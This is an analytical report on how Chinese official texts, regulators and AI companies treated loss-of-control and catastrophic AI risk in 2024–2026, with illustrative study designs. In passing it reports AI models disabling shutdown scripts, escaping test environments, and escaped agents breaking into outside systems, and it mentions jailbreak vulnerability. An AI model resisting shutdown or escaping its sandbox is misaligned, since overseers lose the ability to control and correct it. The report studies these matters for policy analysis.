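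Sheehan and Singer see growing official concern about severe risks. They rely mainly on framework 2.0, which they value because it is written mainly for Chinese readers and because influential technical bodies, universities and companies helped draft it. They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the framework's most important updates because it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

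The China Media Project, by contrast, holds that "safety" in Chinese official language still centres on political control. Parts of framework 3.0 support that view. TC260 names illegal information as the result when attackers get a model past its guardrails, and illegal output as a possible result of bad training data. Chen's concern with ideological security also fits. But political control can't explain the box on models that disable a shutdown script, since that behaviour doesn't involve forbidden content.

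The two sides disagree less about priority than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer expect content control to remain at the front of Chinese AI policy, and they think China gives development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions. They claim that severe risks have joined a list of nearly thirty items, while the China Media Project asks what the official idea of safety is mainly for. Severe risks can join the list without changing that main purpose.

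The choice of texts explains much of the rest. The binding rules mostly cover content, data and labelling, while runaway AI appears in the voluntary frameworks. Which group to use depends on whether the question is what the state already requires or what its advisers think it may need to require later.

In April 2026, TC260 named six priorities for new standards that year, according to Concordia AI. They included agent safety, safety guardrails, data protection, services that imitate human company and the grading of risks, but loss of control wasn't a separate priority. A later report on agent security dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene, which suggest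 some concern about loss of human control. These measures would help against a runaway system, but someone concerned only about leaks might want them too.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by observers at the World AI Conference, also treats safety as one subject alongside hardware, open models, data and governance. It describes how China is building around limits on computing power.

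The news agency AFP explained the change differently. In *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, carried by Hürriyet Daily News, it reported that Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the newest models changed how they saw the dangers. This fits Chen's article and a section of framework 3.0 on cyberattack, where TC260 describes models that completed multi-step attacks and broke out of test environments. If AFP is right, attention to catastrophic risk rose in 2026 mainly because officials feared attacks on China, and fear of a superintelligent AI had little to do with it.

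These accounts can overlap. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. An official who cares only about political stability therefore has a reason to worry about a runaway system. Coders could record which harm each passage mentions, such as forbidden content, damaged infrastructure or danger to human survival, rather than having to choose between "political control" and "loss of control" for a whole text. If the passages added since 2024 mostly mention forbidden content, that would support the China Media Project's interpretation, while a focus on infrastructure or human survival would support Sheehan and Singer's.

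Showing that China and the United States are converging requires measurements from both countries, so a rise in Chinese attention is not enough. If the share of texts discussing severe risks rose from 10 to 20 percent in China and from 30 to 40 percent in the United States, Chinese attention would have doubled, but the gap would still be 20 percentage points. If the Chinese share instead stayed at 10 percent while the American share fell from 30 to 15 percent, the gap would shrink to 5 points without any change in China.

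### How much of the rise is Chinese

AI became more capable and more worrying worldwide between 2023 and 2026, so part of the rise would probably have happened in any country that followed the news. As Trump and Xi prepared to meet in May 2026, ChinaTalk credited Anthropic's Mythos with suddenly putting AI safety back on the agenda between the two governments. TC260 attributes the cases in its box on misbehaving models to industry reports. One case, in which a model broke into real outside systems, resembles the intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents that The Straits Times dates to July 2026, two months before framework 3.0.

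The wording on self-improving AI may have spread in the same way. Speakers at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in July 2026, including the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Chinese experts, discussed recursive self-improvement. TC260 used a Chinese equivalent of the term in September. But the order of events doesn't prove that the forum influenced TC260. A year earlier, after briefing the Politburo, Zheng Nanning had warned of AI that directs its own training, so TC260 could have taken the idea from a Chinese scientist.

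Some of the evidence points to causes inside China. TC260 published its scenario of AI competing for control in 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. In August 2026 a Chinese model also failed, as American ones had, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese regulator would have reason to respond to that failure even if nobody abroad were discussing extinction.

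To separate the two influences, researchers would need a comparison group: countries that heard the same news but didn't share China's domestic politics. The calculation subtracts the change in that group from the change in China. Take invented figures for UN statements on AI that name loss of control:

| | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | +30 points |
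| Comparison countries | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | +20 points |

Two-thirds of the Chinese rise also appears in the other countries, which leaves 10 points that might be specific to China. The margin of error is large:

> standard error = √(0.1 × 0.9/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.13

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +36 points. With the same percentages and comparison group, China would have to make about 300 statements in each period for the interval to exclude zero. Even a well-designed study is therefore unlikely to detect a modest Chinese effect at the UN, though it could detect a very large one.

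The method assumes that attention in China would otherwise have changed as it did in the comparison countries, so the choice of countries matters. The 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues coded would be a good start because they follow the same news, but none has a frontier developer. China does, and its developers' growing abilities could raise official concern for reasons unrelated to foreign talk. A second group of countries with advanced developers, such as the United States and France, would help show how much this difference matters.

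Researchers should also leave joint declarations that China signed out of the comparison group, because those texts may repeat Chinese wording, and they should compare UN statements with other UN statements. TC260's framework has no obvious foreign equivalent published every September, so researchers can use its three editions to trace how Chinese technical thinking changed, but not to determine how much of the change began in China.

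## Whether written attention matches conduct

Comparing China's statements with other countries' would not show whether China acts on them. If the language about risk reflects concern, binding measures or measures that require sacrifice should follow, perhaps after a year or two.

Analysts can weigh an act in the same way as a silence in a text, by asking how likely an unconcerned government or company would have been to do the same thing. In terms of odds:

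> odds of concern after the act = odds before × P(act | concerned) / P(act | unconcerned)

Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that a concerned government would warn about AI in a given speech 90 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 60 percent of the time, since warnings are easy to give. The ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises a 50 percent estimate that the government is concerned to only 60 percent. If a concerned company would strip dangerous material from its training data 30 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 5 percent, the ratio is 6, and a 50 percent estimate that the company is concerned rises to 86 percent. But if unconcerned companies also had a commercial reason to strip the material, and did so 20 percent of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.5.

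The texts express the state's position, but companies build nearly all the models. The most direct test of whether conduct matches the texts is therefore what the state does. What companies do is relevant only where the state has ordered something or where managers treat official language as a hint of future rules.

### What developers publish

The largest review of Chinese companies' conduct suggests that it matches written attention poorly. China Economic Review (2026) reports, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

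| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The 13 releases missing from the first and last rows presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model released. For 22 of the 31 models with results, the results came after launch, too late for outsiders to object beforehand.

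Concordia AI's survey of developers found more disclosure, with three of the thirteen companies, or 23 percent, having published risk evaluations. Both figures can be right because SemiAnalysis counted releases and Concordia AI counted companies. If thirteen companies each released 20 models, and three of them published results for one model each, 23 percent of companies would have published results, but only 1.2 percent of releases would have them. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count averaged 95 releases each, which probably include many minor versions. Checking whether each company published results for its most capable model would be a better test of attention to frontier risk.

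The SemiAnalysis total also pools almost six years, so it can't show whether disclosure rose after official texts began to mention loss of control.

Companies may also test their models without publishing the results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and hacking ability but kept the results private. Since August 2023, regulators have required public-facing models that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment before release. Many of the 813 models without disclosures may therefore have gone through an official check, though that check largely concerns political content, discrimination and users' rights.

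Private testing also makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to assess the safety of models before releasing them. They could honour that pledge without publishing anything, so the SemiAnalysis count doesn't prove that they broke it. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories to an earlier set of pledges, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, had fulfilled them by the second half of 2025, although compliance was patchy worldwide.

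SemiAnalysis's figures don't apply the same count to foreign developers, so they don't allow a sound comparison. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses Chinese and foreign companies together, but it judges whole companies and doesn't give a disclosure rate for releases. It rates the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and criticises the American company Meta for suppressing internal dissent.

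Stanford researchers found "some evidence" that Chinese developers focus less on AI safety than American ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The article also cites tests by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times more vulnerable than comparable American models to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Those tests measured how well safeguards worked, not how much a company publishes.

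### From framework to standard

The state's record is easier to follow because most of its steps have dates. Zhang and colleagues describe these:

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules on generative AI, with assessments before release | Binding |
| September 2024 | TC260's framework 1.0 | None |
| December 2024 | Draft guide to AI emergency response | None |
| January 2025 | Draft plan for AI safety standards, based on the framework | None |
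| April 2025 | National standard on security requirements for generative AI | Recommended |
| September 2025 | Final emergency guide and framework 2.0 | None |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law revised to mention AI risk monitoring | Binding |

The plan for standards and the emergency guide both followed the framework. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. TC260 would have had little reason to do such practical work for show.

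However, much of the concern about severe risks disappeared over time. The April 2025 standard covers 31 risks related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. By then, TC260 had dropped its mention of chemical and biological weapons, and the emergency guide mentions frontier risks only in passing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current measures mainly target content and security problems, and recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks.

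Regulators introduced the binding assessments a year before the first framework, and for other reasons. An analyst who matched "safety texts" with "safety rules" without checking their subjects might wrongly credit the framework with those assessments.

Zhang and colleagues see stronger evidence in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring. They take this to mean that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the list also includes network data security, so it doesn't show how severe an AI incident the drafters had in mind.

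State testing has mostly dealt with more ordinary failures than loss of control. On 13 July 2026, four days before Xi named loss of control in Shanghai, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a benchmark for AI models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. If the authorities took Xi's clause as an instruction, they might later add tests of whether a model resists shutdown, and the date of that change would be worth recording.

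### Rules on agents and exports

The 2026 rules on AI agents fit the texts better. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, eight months before the CAC and other bodies listed "operational loss of control" in their guidelines on agents. In between, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety that proposed eight new standards and prioritized six of them for the next one or two years, according to Concordia AI.

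The security flaws in OpenClaw, the agent that prompted official warnings in early 2026, offer another explanation. Regulators would have wanted rules after that even if no one had written about runaway AI. TC260 also added its long appendix on agents to the framework in September 2026, four months after the guidelines, so some of the most detailed writing on agents came after regulators had acted.

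Two other rules from the same spring show that Chinese regulators will impose some expensive safety requirements and back away from others, though neither rule is specifically about frontier AI. In December 2025, regulators proposed requiring a person to take over a conversation with an AI companion in a crisis, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final version, in April 2026, replaced this with a softer duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. Also in April, however, the industry ministry and nine other institutions removed the words "where conditions permit" from a requirement that companies and research institutes set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects, which made it stricter.

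In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministry feared losing control over who obtains the technology, so a coder should not count that phrase as loss of control of AI.

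Export controls are stronger evidence of concern than speeches because they cost exporters money. China's draft controls on AI technology followed several official warnings about AI-aided hacking, but the experts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the aim was to stop core technology from leaving the country. The draft also covers solar panel manufacturing, which is unrelated to frontier AI risk. It exempts AI technology that is already public through open source, which is how anyone abroad can obtain many of the most capable Chinese models.

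### Moonshot's missing data

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some capability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Removing this material is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because users of an open model can strip out its safeguards.

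On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5 percent and the released model 81.0. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. The share of the improvement that Moonshot gave up was therefore:

> (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 17 percent

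So the loss was modest, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and its figures are consistent with that aim. It scored DeepSeek's rival open model at 85.7 percent, which is above the released version of Kimi but below the uncut version.

Official texts came first here as well. In September, TC260 had described AI systems that carry out multi-step attacks, and the draft export controls appeared a week before the release. That week is probably too short for the draft to have changed how Moonshot trained the model. The company also had other reasons to act. Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, and British and American government evaluators found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to NIST,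 the US standards institute. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot could therefore benefit from looking careful in Washington as well as in Beijing.

Other companies acted within weeks. Tencent limited cybersecurity data in its new Hy4 model to reduce the risk of misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to accompany the weights with system cards, which document a model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke reported that the resulting 81-page card made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

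These acts came after the SemiAnalysis count, so they don't contradict it. They also came shortly after the count made news, so embarrassment may explain some of them. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that AI able to improve itself would require international cooperation to keep the world safe, but Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views.

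### What international texts are for

If what officials write in international texts matches conduct only weakly, they aren't necessarily lying. Officials can choose words for their effect on an audience rather than to state what they believe, which social scientists call signalling.

One purpose is to win partners. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Lily Ottinger pointed to the July 2026 speech's cooperation projects for Belt and Road countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and Southeast Asia. Governments that want to build on Chinese models would like to hear that the models are safe. A reassuring line about control would help win them over even if its author had never thought about runaway AI.

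China also wants to shape institutions. When Premier Li launched the 2025 Action Plan, he announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally in Shanghai. In its founding document, CnAISDA called for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is stronger than anything in the four leading texts. Yet in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, as AI Frontiers noted, so it lacked the means to set such thresholds itself.

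China can also use texts to answer rivals. In September 2026, after American AI leaders called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Later that month, in Washington, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Together, the two statements let China look responsible while rejecting a slowdown that might preserve an American lead.

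The strongest language often appears in texts that aren't written for foreigners, which suggests that signalling to them doesn't explain everything. A TC260 framework written mainly for Chinese readers described AI competing with people for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing down. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump, so it may have been partly intended for foreign readers, but a theory journal is an odd place for a message meant only for Washington.

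### Quoting the words back

Even insincere language can matter once it is public, because other people can use it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, begin their case for mandatory safety policies with Xi's call, at the April 2025 Politburo session, for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Four of the six authors work at Chinese universities, where a proposal that carries out the president's instructions is easier to defend than one borrowed from California. An official who opposed the proposal would have to explain why Xi's words don't support it, whatever Xi meant by them.

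If Chinese diplomats ask for AI to remain under human control, foreign negotiators, too, can ask which tests China requires to ensure that it does. By refusing to answer, China would lose some credibility with the partners its texts are meant to attract.

Vague phrases are much harder to check against conduct. Any government can claim that its AI is under human control, but a promise to assess models before release gives critics something specific to verify. A codebook's specificity score therefore also indicates how easily others could hold the author to the text.

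### Two outcomes to check

A future study could compare text scores with one outcome for companies and another for the state.

For companies, a study could measure the share of new models with a safety result published at or before launch, which was 1.1 percent in the SemiAnalysis count. If the true share rose to 5 percent, about 120 new releases would be enough for a 95% interval to exclude no change. The nine companies have averaged about 150 releases a year, so a study could detect such a rise within a year. Researchers should count foreign developers by the same rule and report flagship models separately so that minor versions don't dominate the result.

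For the state, the outcome to track could be the first binding rule requiring developers to test models before release for loss of control or help with weapons. Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle, Thorbecke reports, although two state media articles had argued in April that China was not ready for a single AI law. TC260's six priority standards on agents should provide an earlier, weaker check. If they appear on schedule, by about spring 2028, a coder can look in them for a test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop.
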